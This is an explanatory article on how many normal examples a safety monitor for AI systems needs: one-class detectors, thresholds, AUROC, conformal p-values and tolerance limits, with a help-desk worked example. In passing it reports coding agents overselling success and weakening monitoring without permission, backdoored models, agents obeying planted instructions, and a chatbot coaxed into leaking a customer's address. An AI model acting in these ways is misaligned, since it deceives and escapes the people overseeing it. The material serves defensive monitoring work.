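# How many examples does it take to define normal behavior for a safety monitor?

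## How a monitor turns normal examples into an alarm

A safety monitor is a system that scores the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system and raises an alarm when a score is too high. The AI system might be a chatbot that answers customers, or an agent, which is a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The deployer, the organization that runs the AI system in its own product, sets up the monitor and decides what follows an alarm, such as having a person review the conversation or having the software block the reply.

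A one-class detector, also known as a novelty detector, learns from normal examples alone, whereas many monitors learn from labeled examples of harm. It gives each new item an anomaly score, which is higher the less the item resembles the normal examples. Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, trace the idea to work from 1975 and explain it with a factory machine. Measurements of the machine running properly are easy to collect, but most of its possible faults have never happened, and waiting for them would be expensive or dangerous.

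### Why a deployer would learn from normal examples

Deployers of language models are often in the same position as the factory. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding-agent runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them because staff were attacking the system as a test, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. Less extreme misconduct is more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined a public collection of real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents overselling their success in 1.8% of sessions, and of agents weakening review or monitoring without permission in 1.9%. At these rates, a deployer with 200 sessions has perhaps four bad examples of each kind, and has to find them before using them.

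Even a good collection of bad examples would leave gaps. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, observe that labeled anomalies often do not exist, and that those that do rarely cover every way something can go wrong. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured the effect of such gaps. They trained a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, on about 85,000 labeled conversations that deliberately left out seven kinds of failure. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the guard model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of familiar kinds, but on average only 38.8% across the seven unfamiliar kinds, and 0% for one of them, insecure code.

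A one-class detector needs no list of harms. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is an advantage, since a defender who relies on such a list has to keep extending it because an attacker needs only one trick that the classifier has never seen. The paper's guardrail learned from about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. On six benchmarks of toxic and hateful text, it scored a harmful item as more unusual than a harmless one 92% to 99% of the time. On BeaverTails, a set of requests for harmful content, the figure was 61% or 73% depending on the version of the guardrail, where chance would give 50%. The premise that harmful prompts look unusual therefore holds much better for some harms than for others. A polite, well-formed request for something dangerous may look ordinary.

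Unusual items can also be harmless. Feng and colleagues describe the guard model as checking whether an item is safe and the one-class detector as checking whether it is familiar. Adding a one-class detector to the guard model raised average detection of the unfamiliar failures from 38.8% to 44.8%. But the combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in machine-translated Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the normal examples reduced the combined monitor's rate to 7.6%.

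A classifier works better than a one-class detector when the deployer has labeled examples of harm and later harm resembles them. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the internal activations of language models. On the five larger models, with 5% of safe items flagged, a simple classifier trained on unsafe examples caught 90.5% to 96.4% of unsafe items, while the best one-class method for each model caught 45.7% to 72.5%. Chen and colleagues do not recommend replacing classifiers with one-class detectors, and Feng and colleagues use the detectors in addition to classifiers.

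The approach looks easy when normal examples are plentiful. Chen and colleagues pooled about 206,000 safe examples per model from existing datasets. But a company opening a help desk next week has none of its own. Ruff and colleagues also warn that normal data can vary widely and change over time.

### From examples to an alarm

The deployer first collects normal examples and checks, as far as possible, that none are harmful. A learning procedure then turns some of them into a scoring rule. One common rule, the Mahalanobis distance, represents each item as a list of numbers, such as a language model's activations when it processes the item. The procedure calculates the average of these numbers across the normal examples and how they spread around that average. A new item's score is its distance from the average, measured in units of that spread. Any rule of this kind relies on what Ruff and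 colleagues call the concentration assumption, that most normal items lie within a small, bounded region. Anomalies may lie anywhere outside it.

Next the deployer scores a calibration set, which consists of normal examples that were not used in the learning. Reusing the old examples would make the threshold too low, because a rule usually fits the examples it came from better than new ones and so gives them lower scores. The monitor would then flag more normal traffic than the deployer intended.

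To set the threshold, the deployer picks a target false alarm rate, α for short, which is the share of normal items it is willing to have flagged. It then looks for the score that only this share of the calibration set exceeds. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule with R for the reference examples that shape the score, C for the calibration set and s(x; R) for the score of an item x:

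threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x; R) for all x in C

The monitor raises an alarm on any new item that scores above the threshold. Replacing example set C while keeping R fixed changes only the threshold, whereas replacing R changes both the scores and the threshold.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built a monitor that follows these steps with 200 clean examples. It measures how a language model's internal state changes from one layer to the next as the model reads a prompt. It estimates the usual size and spread of each change from the 200 examples, then combines the layers into one score. Because the same examples also set the threshold, Min and colleagues leave out one at a time, refit the last stage of the scoring rule on the other 199, and score the one they left out. They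 set the threshold at the score that 10% of the left-out examples exceed. If a prompt scores above the threshold, the user gets a standard safe message instead of the model's answer.

In tests on models with backdoors (hidden triggers an attacker planted during training), this monitor flagged between 12.5% and 15.7% of clean prompts on average, depending on the model, against a target of 10%. The precaution may partly explain the excess, because it refits only the last stage. The averages and spreads from the earlier stage still include the example that is supposed to be new, which makes its score slightly too low. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a monitor for groups of agents that jointly probe a system while each looks harmless, avoids this problem by learning from 72 harmless streams of web requests and setting its threshold with 299 others.

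### Twenty help-desk conversations

Suppose a company puts an AI help desk on its website and buys a monitor for it. The vendor has already learned the monitor's scoring rule from ordinary conversations elsewhere, so the company only has to set the threshold. Staff pick 20 ordinary conversations from a week's trial with invited customers and run them through the monitor. After launch, the help desk handles 10,000 conversations a day. The scores in this example are invented.

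| Conversations in the calibration set | Anomaly scores |
|---|---|
| Passwords and log-in trouble | 12, 15, 17, 18, 21, 24 |
| Deliveries | 22, 25, 27, 28, 31 |
| Invoices and refunds | 30, 33, 35, 36, 42 |
| Faulty products | 39, 46, 53 |
| A customer who pastes in a long error log | 71 |

Staff also write five harmful conversations, which they use only to test the monitor. In one, a user coaxes the chatbot into giving out another customer's address. The five conversations score 48, 57, 62, 66 and 88.

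The false alarm rate is the share of normal items that raise an alarm. With the threshold at 53, only one normal conversation, the one with the error log, scores higher, so the rate is 1 in 20, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that raise an alarm, here four of the five, or 80%. Khan and Madden point out that normal examples alone can be used to estimate the false alarm rate but not the detection rate. The company has only a rough estimate of its detection rate, and only for the kinds of harm its staff thought of.

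AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking and needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random normal one, with a tie counting as half. Five harmful and 20 normal conversations make 100 pairs, and the harmful conversation scores higher in 95 of them. In the other five pairs, the harmful conversation at 48 scores below the normal ones at 53 and 71, and the harmful ones at 57, 62 and 66 each score below the normal one at 71. The AUROC is 0.95, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

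### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Even if a monitor has an AUROC of 0.95, its usefulness depends on where the company sets the threshold.

| Threshold | Normal conversations flagged | False alarms a day at that rate | Harmful conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| 53 | 1 of 20 | 500 | 4 of 5 |
| 46 | 2 of 20 | 1,000 | 5 of 5 |
| 35 | 6 of 20 | 3,000 | 5 of 5 |

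The AUROC is the same in every row. An employee who wants no false alarms and sets the threshold at the highest score in the sample misses four of the five harmful conversations. That score is 71 only because one customer happened to paste in an error log during the trial. The daily figures assume that the share flagged among the 20 will hold for all later traffic. The realized false alarm rate, which is the share of normal items that a particular threshold flags in the long run, can be well above or below the share in the sample.

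A change in the scores can cause a similar problem. Suppose the vendor updates the monitor and every score rises by 15. The ranking of the conversations doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.95. But the old threshold of 53 now flags five of the 20 normal conversations, which would mean 2,500 false alarms a day.

AUROC can mislead in this way because it gives every pair equal weight. At a strict target, detection depends on how harmful items compare with the few highest-scoring normal ones, and those comparisons are a small share of all pairs. If all five harmful conversations had scored 60, the AUROC would still be 0.95, but a threshold of 71 would catch none of them.

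*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result. One of Gao's monitors uses an agent's activations to predict whether the agent will follow malicious instructions planted in its data. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Two related monitors with thresholds meant for 10% false alarms had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Some of this may come from a difference in counting, since the AUROC compares single attempts while the alarm rates apply to cases of ten attempts, any of which can raise the alarm. Unlike one-class detectors, Gao's monitors also learned from labeled outcomes, but their thresholds come from safe examples in much the same way.

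*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) found the same gap with a one-class monitor tested on two collections of agent runs from other projects. The AUROCs were close, at 0.745 and 0.779. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the monitor caught 4.8% of failed runs in the first collection, about the same as flagging 5% of runs at random, and 31.1% of unsafe runs in the second.

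### What "how many examples" can mean

A monitor therefore needs examples for two purposes. The first is to learn a scoring rule that ranks harmful items above normal ones. In the help-desk case the vendor does this, and the number needed depends on how varied normal conversations are and on the kind of rule. The second is to set a threshold whose realized false alarm rate is close to the target, or reliably below it. The company uses its 20 conversations for this, and even with an excellent scoring rule, the number needed depends on the target and on how sure the company wants to be.

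The examples may also differ from later traffic, and a larger sample cannot settle whether they do. The company's 20 conversations come from invited customers in a trial week. With 20,000 conversations from the same week, the company could set a very precise threshold for invited customers, but that threshold could still be wrong for the public.

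## False alarm rates on average and for a single deployer

If the public uses the help desk just as the invited customers did in the trial week, the 20 calibration conversations are a fair sample of later traffic, and the only problem is their small number. A threshold of 53 flagged one of the 20, or 5%. If many companies each set a threshold this way from their own 20 conversations, their monitors would flag an average of 9.5% of later normal conversations. A single company's rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 18%. A different way of counting removes the bias in the average, but only more examples reduce the variation between companies.

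### Ranking a new score among the old ones

A conformal p-value is the rank of a new score among the calibration scores, expressed as a fraction. For a new item with score s and a calibration set of n scores, the formula is:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

The extra 1 in each half of the fraction counts the new item itself. With the company's 20 calibration scores, three new conversations would get these p-values:

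| New score | Calibration scores at least as high | Conformal p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 (42, 46, 53 and 71) | 5/21 = 23.8% |
| 60 | 1 (71) | 2/21 = 9.5% |
| 88 | 0 | 1/21 = 4.8% |

A small p-value means that few normal conversations would look as unusual as this one. It is not the probability that the conversation is harmless, which also depends on how common harmful conversations are and how they score. The monitor raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below the target false alarm rate α.

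The name comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that attach error rates to any model's output by comparing new items with calibration items. For a monitor, the basic guarantee is that a new normal item has at most an α chance of raising an alarm. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) stresses that this guarantee holds even if the model is very poor and the sample is small.

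### Why the guarantee holds on average

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. We add the next normal conversation's score to the 20 calibration scores and sort all 21 from highest to lowest. If the new conversation differs from the others only in having come last, it has a 1 in 21 chance of landing in each place, including the highest.

If no two scores are equal, the p-value is simply the new score's place divided by 21. The monitor therefore raises an alarm when that place is at most 21α. With a target of 10%, 21α is 2.1, so the top two places raise an alarm and the chance of a false alarm is 2/21, or 9.5%. With a target of 5%, only the top place does, and the chance is 1/21, or 4.8%. In general:

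chance of a false alarm = (α(n + 1), rounded down) / (n + 1), which is at most α

Rounding down lowers the average false alarm rate by less than 1/(n + 1), so with a large calibration set the average is almost exactly the target. Ties don't break the guarantee, because the formula counts every calibration score "at least as high" as the new one, so a tie makes the p-value larger and an alarm less likely.

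The step about equally likely places relies on exchangeability. Calibration and later items are exchangeable when every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but independence isn't necessary. If staff drew 21 conversations at random from a closed archive without putting any back, the draws would not be independent, because each would change what was left for the next, but every order would still be equally likely.

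Staff can break exchangeability without noticing. Suppose they had left out the customer conversation with the long error log because it didn't look typical. The 20 examples would then be less unusual than real traffic, so the proof would no longer apply, and new normal conversations would rank at the top more than 1 time in 21.

On the other hand, the proof doesn't depend on the quality of the scores, and the guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that gave each conversation a random number would have valid p-values, but it would flag harmful conversations no more often than normal ones.

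The rank argument also explains the 9.5% average, or 2/21, for the company's threshold of 53. A new conversation that scores above 53 must rank first or second among the 21 scores, because only one calibration score, the 71, can be above it. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa et al., 2025) derives the same shortfall in coverage for engineering models, such as those that predict the air pressure on an aircraft. If the modeler uses the plain 95% quantile of a small calibration set, average coverage falls below 95%. With 20 examples, the shortfall is 4.5 percentage points.

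The correction is to set k equal to α(n + 1), rounded down, and use the k-th highest calibration score as the threshold. For a 5% target and 20 examples, k is 1, so the company's threshold is the top score, 71. The correction matters much less with a large sample. With 1,000 examples, a threshold that flags exactly 50 of them has an average false alarm rate of 5.1%.

### The smallest possible p-value

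The p-value calculation includes the new conversation itself, so with n examples the p-value can't fall below 1/(n + 1), however unusual the conversation is. With 20 examples, the minimum is 1/21, or 4.8%.

A monitor with 20 calibration examples and a 1% target therefore never raises an alarm. Even a conversation that scored 10,000 would have a p-value of 4.8%. The guarantee still holds because there are no false alarms, but the monitor is useless. A deployer could overlook the problem, because a week without alarms is what they hope to see.

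The monitor can raise an alarm only if 1/(n + 1) is no greater than the target false alarm rate α, so the number of examples n must be at least 1/α − 1. A 5% target requires at least 19 examples, a 1% target 99, and a 0.1% target 999. With 10,000 normal conversations a day, these targets correspond to 500, 100 and 10 false alarms a day.

The floor follows from using ranks alone. One normal conversation in 21 ranks highest by chance, and a rank doesn't show how far the new score exceeds the previous highest. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe this as a possible limitation of conformal methods, or perhaps a strength, since a method that assumes so little cannot support very confident statements. They say a method with an accurate statistical model of the data may detect more outliers, but they prefer conformal p-values when a deployer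 has clean examples and no accurate model.

### One company gets one threshold

The 4.8% average is taken over both which conversations end up in the calibration set and which conversation comes next. A company gets 10,000 new conversations a day, so chance variation among them soon evens out. But it draws its calibration set only once and applies the resulting threshold to every conversation that follows.

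Suppose a second company has the same monitor and the same kind of customers, but nobody pastes in an error log during its trial, and its highest calibration score is 44. Until it recalibrates, it will have many more false alarms than the company with a threshold of 71. The guarantee covers the average across these two companies and all others like them. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) explains that if a user runs the procedure twice with fresh calibration data, the two long-run error rates will differ, even with an infinite number of test items.

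Statisticians call the guarantee on average "marginal". A calibration-conditional guarantee applies to the actual false alarm rate of one particular threshold, in the form "with 90% confidence, this company's rate is at most α". Bates and colleagues describe a researcher or company that buys an expensive set of clean examples and builds a detector from it. The marginal guarantee suggests that the method works on average across many such buyers, which may not reassure any one of them.

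### The distribution of realized rates

If each company sets its threshold at the k-th highest of n independent calibration scores, and no scores are tied, the realized false alarm rate varies between companies exactly according to a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Beta distributions are a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1.

To see why, we can replace each calibration score with the share of all normal conversations that would score higher. If 2% of normal conversations would score above 71, then 71 becomes 0.02. A random normal conversation has a 2% chance of being in the top 2%, a 30% chance of being in the top 30%, and so on. So for any monitor and any traffic, these shares behave like numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

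The share that belongs to the threshold is also its realized false alarm rate, because both are the proportion of normal conversations above it. Higher scores have smaller shares, so the k-th highest score has the k-th smallest share. The realized rate is therefore the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. For that number to fall at a value r, one of the n numbers must be at r, k − 1 of them below it and n − k above it. This gives the density of the distribution:

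density at r = n! / ((k − 1)! (n − k)!) × r^(k − 1) × (1 − r)^(n − k)

This is the formula for Beta(k, n + 1 − k). Its mean is k/(n + 1), the same average as in the rank argument.

For practical questions, counting is easier than using the density. A company's rate exceeds r exactly when fewer than k of its calibration scores come from the top r of normal traffic. If the threshold is the highest score, this means that none of them do, which has probability (1 − r)^n. For 20 examples with the top score as the threshold:

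| Realized false alarm rate above | False alarms a day above | Share of companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 82% |
| 5% | 500 | 36% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 12% |
| 15% | 1,500 | 4% |

The average false alarm rate is 4.8%, or 476 false alarms a day. One company in ten has fewer than 53 a day, and one in ten has more than 1,087. Having very few false alarms can mean that the threshold is too high, which also lets harmful conversations through. The company in the example can't tell from its 20 scores whether its own rate is high or low.

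If companies use the second-highest score, as the company did with 53, their false alarm rates follow a Beta(2, 19) distribution. About 74% of the companies have a rate above 5%, and 39% have a rate above 10%.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) works through a slightly larger case, with 30 calibration examples and a 10% target. The threshold is the third-highest score, and the average false alarm rate is 9.7%. But about 15% of calibration sets lead to a false alarm rate above 15%, and about 4% to a rate above 20%. The paper also reports a recent extension of the Beta law from independent to exchangeable data. As the number of later items grows, the share above the threshold settles at a value that still follows a Beta distribution.

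Samuel Wilks, John Tukey and other statisticians worked out the mathematics in the 1940s, before conformal prediction existed. They used it for tolerance limits, which are thresholds that keep the error rate below a target with a stated confidence. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, applied it to conformal methods that use a separate calibration set. He proved the counting rule above directly from the binomial distribution and showed in an appendix that it agrees with the classical Beta result. *Gentle Introduction* credits him with the formula, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes such guarantees as an increasingly popular line of research.

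Vovk also tried the method on a public collection of 4,601 emails, some of them spam. In each of eight runs, he shuffled the emails and used 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. An error meant the method ruled out an email's true label. The target error rate was 5%, and the eight observed rates ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. Because the two sets were almost the same size, the random choice of test emails should have added about as much variation as the random choice of calibration emails.

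Across his eight runs, the average error rate was 3.6% for legitimate email and 9.1% for spam. An overall rate near the target can also mislead, then, by combining a low rate for one group with a high rate for another. The help desk would have the same problem. Its calibration conversations about faulty products scored far higher than those about passwords, so with any threshold near 50, customers with faulty products would have far more false alarms. A separate threshold for each topic would even out the rates, but each topic would then need its own calibration examples. Vovk suggests keeping the typical group at about 100 examples or more.

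### How many examples give a stable rate

For larger calibration sets, the Beta distribution is close to a bell curve with this standard deviation:

standard deviation of the realized rate ≈ √(α(1 − α)/n)

Suppose the company wants a 1% target and can live with anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which is 50 to 150 false alarms a day. A bell curve has 90% of its area within 1.645 standard deviations of the center. So 1.645 standard deviations must equal 0.5 percentage points, which gives:

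n = 1.645² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,070

At this size, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The exact Beta distribution gives a 91% chance that the false alarm rate lands in the range. Part of the remaining 9% falls below the range, where the company has fewer false alarms than planned but also a less sensitive monitor.

The same calculation works for other targets. In the last two columns of this table, the realized rate falls between 0.5 and 1.5 times the target nine times in ten.

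| Target false alarm rate | Fewest examples for any alarm | Examples for a stable rate | False alarms a day in the stable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | about 100 | 500 to 1,500 |
| 5% | 19 | about 210 | 250 to 750 |
| 1% | 99 | about 1,070 | 50 to 150 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 10,800 | 5 to 15 |

A stable false alarm rate takes about 11 times the minimum number of examples. A deployer who stops at the minimum has to use the top calibration score as the threshold, so the threshold depends on a single unusual conversation. Between 37% and 39% of such deployers exceed their target false alarm rate, and about one in seven more than doubles it. These proportions apply both to a 10% target with nine examples and to a 0.1% target with 999.

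Bates and colleagues give a formula that explains the pattern. The spread of the realized rate, relative to its average, is roughly 1/√(nα), where nα is the number of calibration scores the deployer expects above the threshold. If about 11 scores are above it, the relative spread is 30%, whether the calibration set has 110 scores or 11,000. A large calibration set can therefore still leave the threshold uncertain. With 1,600 calibration points and a 1% target, Bates and colleagues note that a rate above 1.5% is quite possible; under the Beta distribution, its probability is about 3%. With the same 1,600 points and a 10% target, they judge a rate above 12% very unlikely.

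A common rule of thumb, recommended by Angelopoulos and Bates, is to use about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, because an error rate with a 10% target will then typically be between 8% and 12%. That would be precise enough for a monitor with a 10% target. But at 10,000 conversations a day, a 10% rate means 1,000 false alarms, and a company with a small review team will want a much lower target. At a 0.1% target, 1,000 points barely exceed the minimum required, and 13% of companies would have a realized rate above 0.2%.

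A deployer can also use the Beta distribution to judge whether a false alarm rate above the target is due to chance. The monitor that Min and colleagues built had a target of 10%, but its average rates ranged from 12.5% to 15.7%. With 200 independent calibration scores, about one calibration in six would give a rate above 12.5%, but only about one in 70 would give a rate above 15.7%. The reported rates are also averages, so some of the chance variation should cancel out. It is therefore doubtful that chance alone explains the higher rates, which strengthens the case that reusing examples contributed.

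### Many p-values from one calibration set

A deployer may want to know whether a whole batch of conversations looks unusual. An attacker could, for instance, spread an attack over hundreds of conversations, each only slightly odd. Fisher's combination test, a standard method from the statistician Ronald Fisher, looks for this by combining the p-values of all m conversations in a batch:

combined score = −2 × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ)

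Many fairly small p-values add up to a high combined score. If all the conversations are normal and the p-values are independent, the combined score has a known distribution, which makes it possible to choose a cutoff that the score exceeds 5% of the time.

Conformal p-values from one calibration set are not independent. If a company's calibration scores happen to be low, later conversations rank too high against them, and their p-values are all too small. Bates and colleagues show that any two terms summed in the combined score have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration examples. With 1,000 examples the correlation is only about 0.1%, but a batch of 3,000 conversations contains about 4.5 million pairs. Together, these correlations multiply the variance of the combined score by roughly 1 + m/n, where m is the number of conversations in the batch.

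When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the variance is four times as large as Fisher's test assumes, so the standard deviation is twice as large. This puts the 5% cutoff only 0.82 standard deviations above the average instead of the intended 1.645. A value drawn from a bell curve exceeds that point 20.5% of the time, so a test with a nominal error rate of 5% flags about one normal batch in five.

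The 20.5% is again an average over companies. Bates and colleagues calculate that for the worst tenth of calibration sets, the test flags at least 71.7% of normal batches. A bigger batch raises the false alarm rate because it adds terms that share the same error, and the average rate approaches 50% as the batch grows relative to the calibration set. These figures are limits for large calibration sets, so they apply only roughly to a company with 20 examples.

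Bates and colleagues confirmed the problem by simulating 100 practitioners, each with their own calibration set of 1,000 points. None of the test batches contained an outlier, and the nominal error rate was 10%. With ordinary conformal p-values, the actual rate exceeded 10%, especially for large batches. The researchers also prove that a standard procedure for limiting the share of false alarms among all alarms still works on average, and they give a corrected version of Fisher's test that restores the average error rate.

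Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values to give a guarantee that covers an individual company. The deployer chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and the adjustment raises each p-value enough that, for at least 90% of calibration sets, the p-values are valid at every target at once. The adjusted p-values are also independent once the calibration set is fixed, so Fisher's test works without further changes for companies whose adjusted p-values are valid.

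The adjustment makes the monitor less sensitive. With 1,000 calibration points and 90% confidence, one version of it raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8%. The smallest possible p-value rises from 0.1% to about 0.46%, so a company with a 0.2% target would get no alarms. Part of this loss of sensitivity comes from covering every target at once, so a company that needs only one threshold can use a smaller adjustment.

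## Certifying a threshold with a stated confidence

A company that needs only one threshold can use a tolerance limit, which sets the threshold so that, with a stated confidence, the realized false alarm rate is at most the target α. The limit is one-sided, so it guards against too many false alarms but not too few.

The confidence describes the method. If many companies each drew their own calibration set and used the same method at 95% confidence, at least 95% of the companies would have a false alarm rate at or below α.

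### The highest score as the threshold

The simplest tolerance limit is the highest calibration score. Its realized rate exceeds α when all n calibration scores miss the top α of normal traffic, which has probability (1 − α)^n. For 95% confidence, this probability can be at most 5%:

(1 − α)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

For a 5% target, the division gives 58.4, so the company needs 59 examples. The same calculation gives the numbers for other targets and confidence levels:

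| Target false alarm rate | False alarms a day at the target | Examples for 90% confidence | Examples for 95% confidence | Examples for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 500 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Two papers on visual inspection in factories give the number of examples needed for 95% confidence. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) lists it for targets from 10% down to 0.1%, and *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) for 20%, 10% and 5%. These numbers are about three times the minimum needed to raise any alarm, which was 19 examples for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. The 299 streams of web requests used to set the threshold in SwarmReconGuard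 would be just enough to certify a 1% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence, if the streams were independent and the threshold was the highest score.

The factor of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For a small α, the logarithm of 1 − α is about −α, so n is about 3/α. Statisticians use the same approximation in reverse as the "rule of three". If an event never happens in n independent trials, its true rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For example, if none of 300 patients has a serious reaction to a drug, the rate of serious reactions is at most about 1%.

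A company with a fixed number of examples can also run the exact formula in reverse. The lowest rate that n examples can certify with 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Examples | Lowest rate certifiable with 95% confidence | False alarms a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4,507 |
| 10 | 26% | 2,589 |
| 20 | 14% | 1,391 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 149 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

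With 20 conversations and a threshold of 71, the help-desk company can therefore be 95% confident only that it will have no more than about 1,390 false alarms a day. It will probably have far fewer, since the average for companies in its position is 476. It can be 64% confident of meeting its original target of 5%, or 500 a day.

The lower threshold of 53 gives an even weaker guarantee. It is the second-highest of the 20 scores, so it certifies only that the false alarm rate is at most 22%, or about 2,160 false alarms a day. The company also has to choose which rank to use before it sees the scores. If staff look at the list, decide that the error log was a fluke and move down to 53, the guarantee for the top score no longer applies.

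### Using a lower-ranked score

A threshold at the highest score is usually stricter than it needs to be. With 59 examples, it certifies a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but the average rate is 1 in 60, or 1.7%. The company would be allowed 500 false alarms a day but would average 167.

With more examples, the company can use a lower score and keep the same confidence. For the k-th highest score to work, at least k calibration scores must come from the top α of normal traffic. Their number follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The rule is therefore to use the largest k for which:

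probability of at least k heads in n tosses ≥ 95%

The table shows the number of examples at which each rank becomes available, and the average rate that results.

| Threshold | Examples to certify 5% | Average realized rate | Examples to certify 1% | Average realized rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 59 | 1.7% | 299 | 0.33% |
| Second-highest | 93 | 2.1% | 473 | 0.42% |
| Third-highest | 124 | 2.4% | 628 | 0.48% |
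| Tenth-highest | 311 | 3.2% | 1,568 | 0.64% |

Even with 1,568 examples, the average rate is only about two thirds of the certified 1%. The guarantee causes this gap, which shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. The 1,070 examples that gave a stable rate around 1% would also certify a rate of at most 1%, but the company would have to use the sixth-highest score as its threshold instead of the tenth. Min and colleagues built their monitor with 200 examples and a 10% target, and its threshold was at roughly the 20th-highest score. Certifying that target would require the 13th-highest.

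*Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (Murphy, 1948) gives graphs for applying the rule to samples of up to 500. A spreadsheet can now do this for any sample size.

Many monitors round their scores, so several calibration scores may be equal. Deng proves that the rule still holds if the monitor raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold. Let q be the lowest score that no more than α of normal items exceed. At least α of normal items then score q or higher. If at least k calibration scores are q or higher, the k-th highest is also q or higher, so no more than α of normal items exceed that k-th highest score. Each calibration score has at least an α chance of being q or higher, so the binomial calculation never overstates the confidence.

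The calculation does, however, need calibration examples that are independent and not merely exchangeable.

Deng tested the rule on photographs of factory products, using 150 normal images, a 10% target and 95% confidence. With these settings, the threshold is the ninth-highest score, and the expected false-alarm rate is 9/151, or 6.0%. Across nine combinations of detector and camera technique, the average false-alarm rates on new normal images were between 4.8% and 6.8%, close to that prediction.

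On a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, one of six runs had a false alarm rate of 12.3%, measured on 786 images. The guarantee allows for some failures. About 3% of calibration sets should lead to a rate above 10%, so the chance of at least one such rate in six independent runs is about 17%. But only about one calibration set in 200 should lead to a rate above 12%. This run may have been unlucky, or the images may not have been fully independent. Deng points out that the images are grouped by file name, and that the dataset's publishers do not state whether the groups come from separate production units.

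The same 150 images are too few to certify a much lower target. Deng calculates that even setting the threshold at the highest score would give only 78% confidence in a 1% rate, and 14% in a 0.1% rate.

### A correction for small samples

*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) turns the rule into a procedure called the Small-Sample Beta Correction. The user enters a target error rate, a confidence level and the number of calibration examples. The procedure checks each rank and returns the lowest-ranked score that meets the request, or "infeasible" if none does. For 20 examples, a 5% target and 95% confidence, it would return "infeasible", which is safer than setting a threshold anyway.

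The procedure uses the Beta distribution of realized rates, which gives the same answer as a binomial calculation. Zwart applies it to classifiers that output a set of possible labels, where an error means leaving out the true label. The same mathematics applies to a monitor, where an error means flagging a normal item.

The procedure can also cover the alarm rate on a limited number of future items instead of the long-run rate. Suppose a deployer promises a client that no more than 10% of the next 100 normal items will raise an alarm. Even if the threshold has a long-run rate of exactly 10%, 13 of those 100 items may score above it. The deployer has to allow for bad luck both in the calibration set and in the next 100 items.

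Zwart simulated this case a million times with 100 calibration examples and a confidence level of 90%, so the guarantee should fail in at most 10% of runs.

| Method | Threshold | Average error rate | Runs with more than 10% errors in the next 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10th-highest score | 9.9% | 41% |
| Small-Sample Beta Correction | 6th-highest score | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Bound for every threshold at once | Highest score | 1.0% | 0.04% |

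The method in the last row uses a general inequality that holds for all thresholds at once. With fewer than about 150 examples, it can't support a 10% target, so the simulation used the highest score instead.

More calibration examples do not remove the random variation in the next 100 items. With 500 examples and no correction, the promise still failed in 42% of runs. This variation matters much less for the help desk, which handles 10,000 conversations a day. At a long-run rate of 1%, it would usually see between 80 and 120 false alarms a day.

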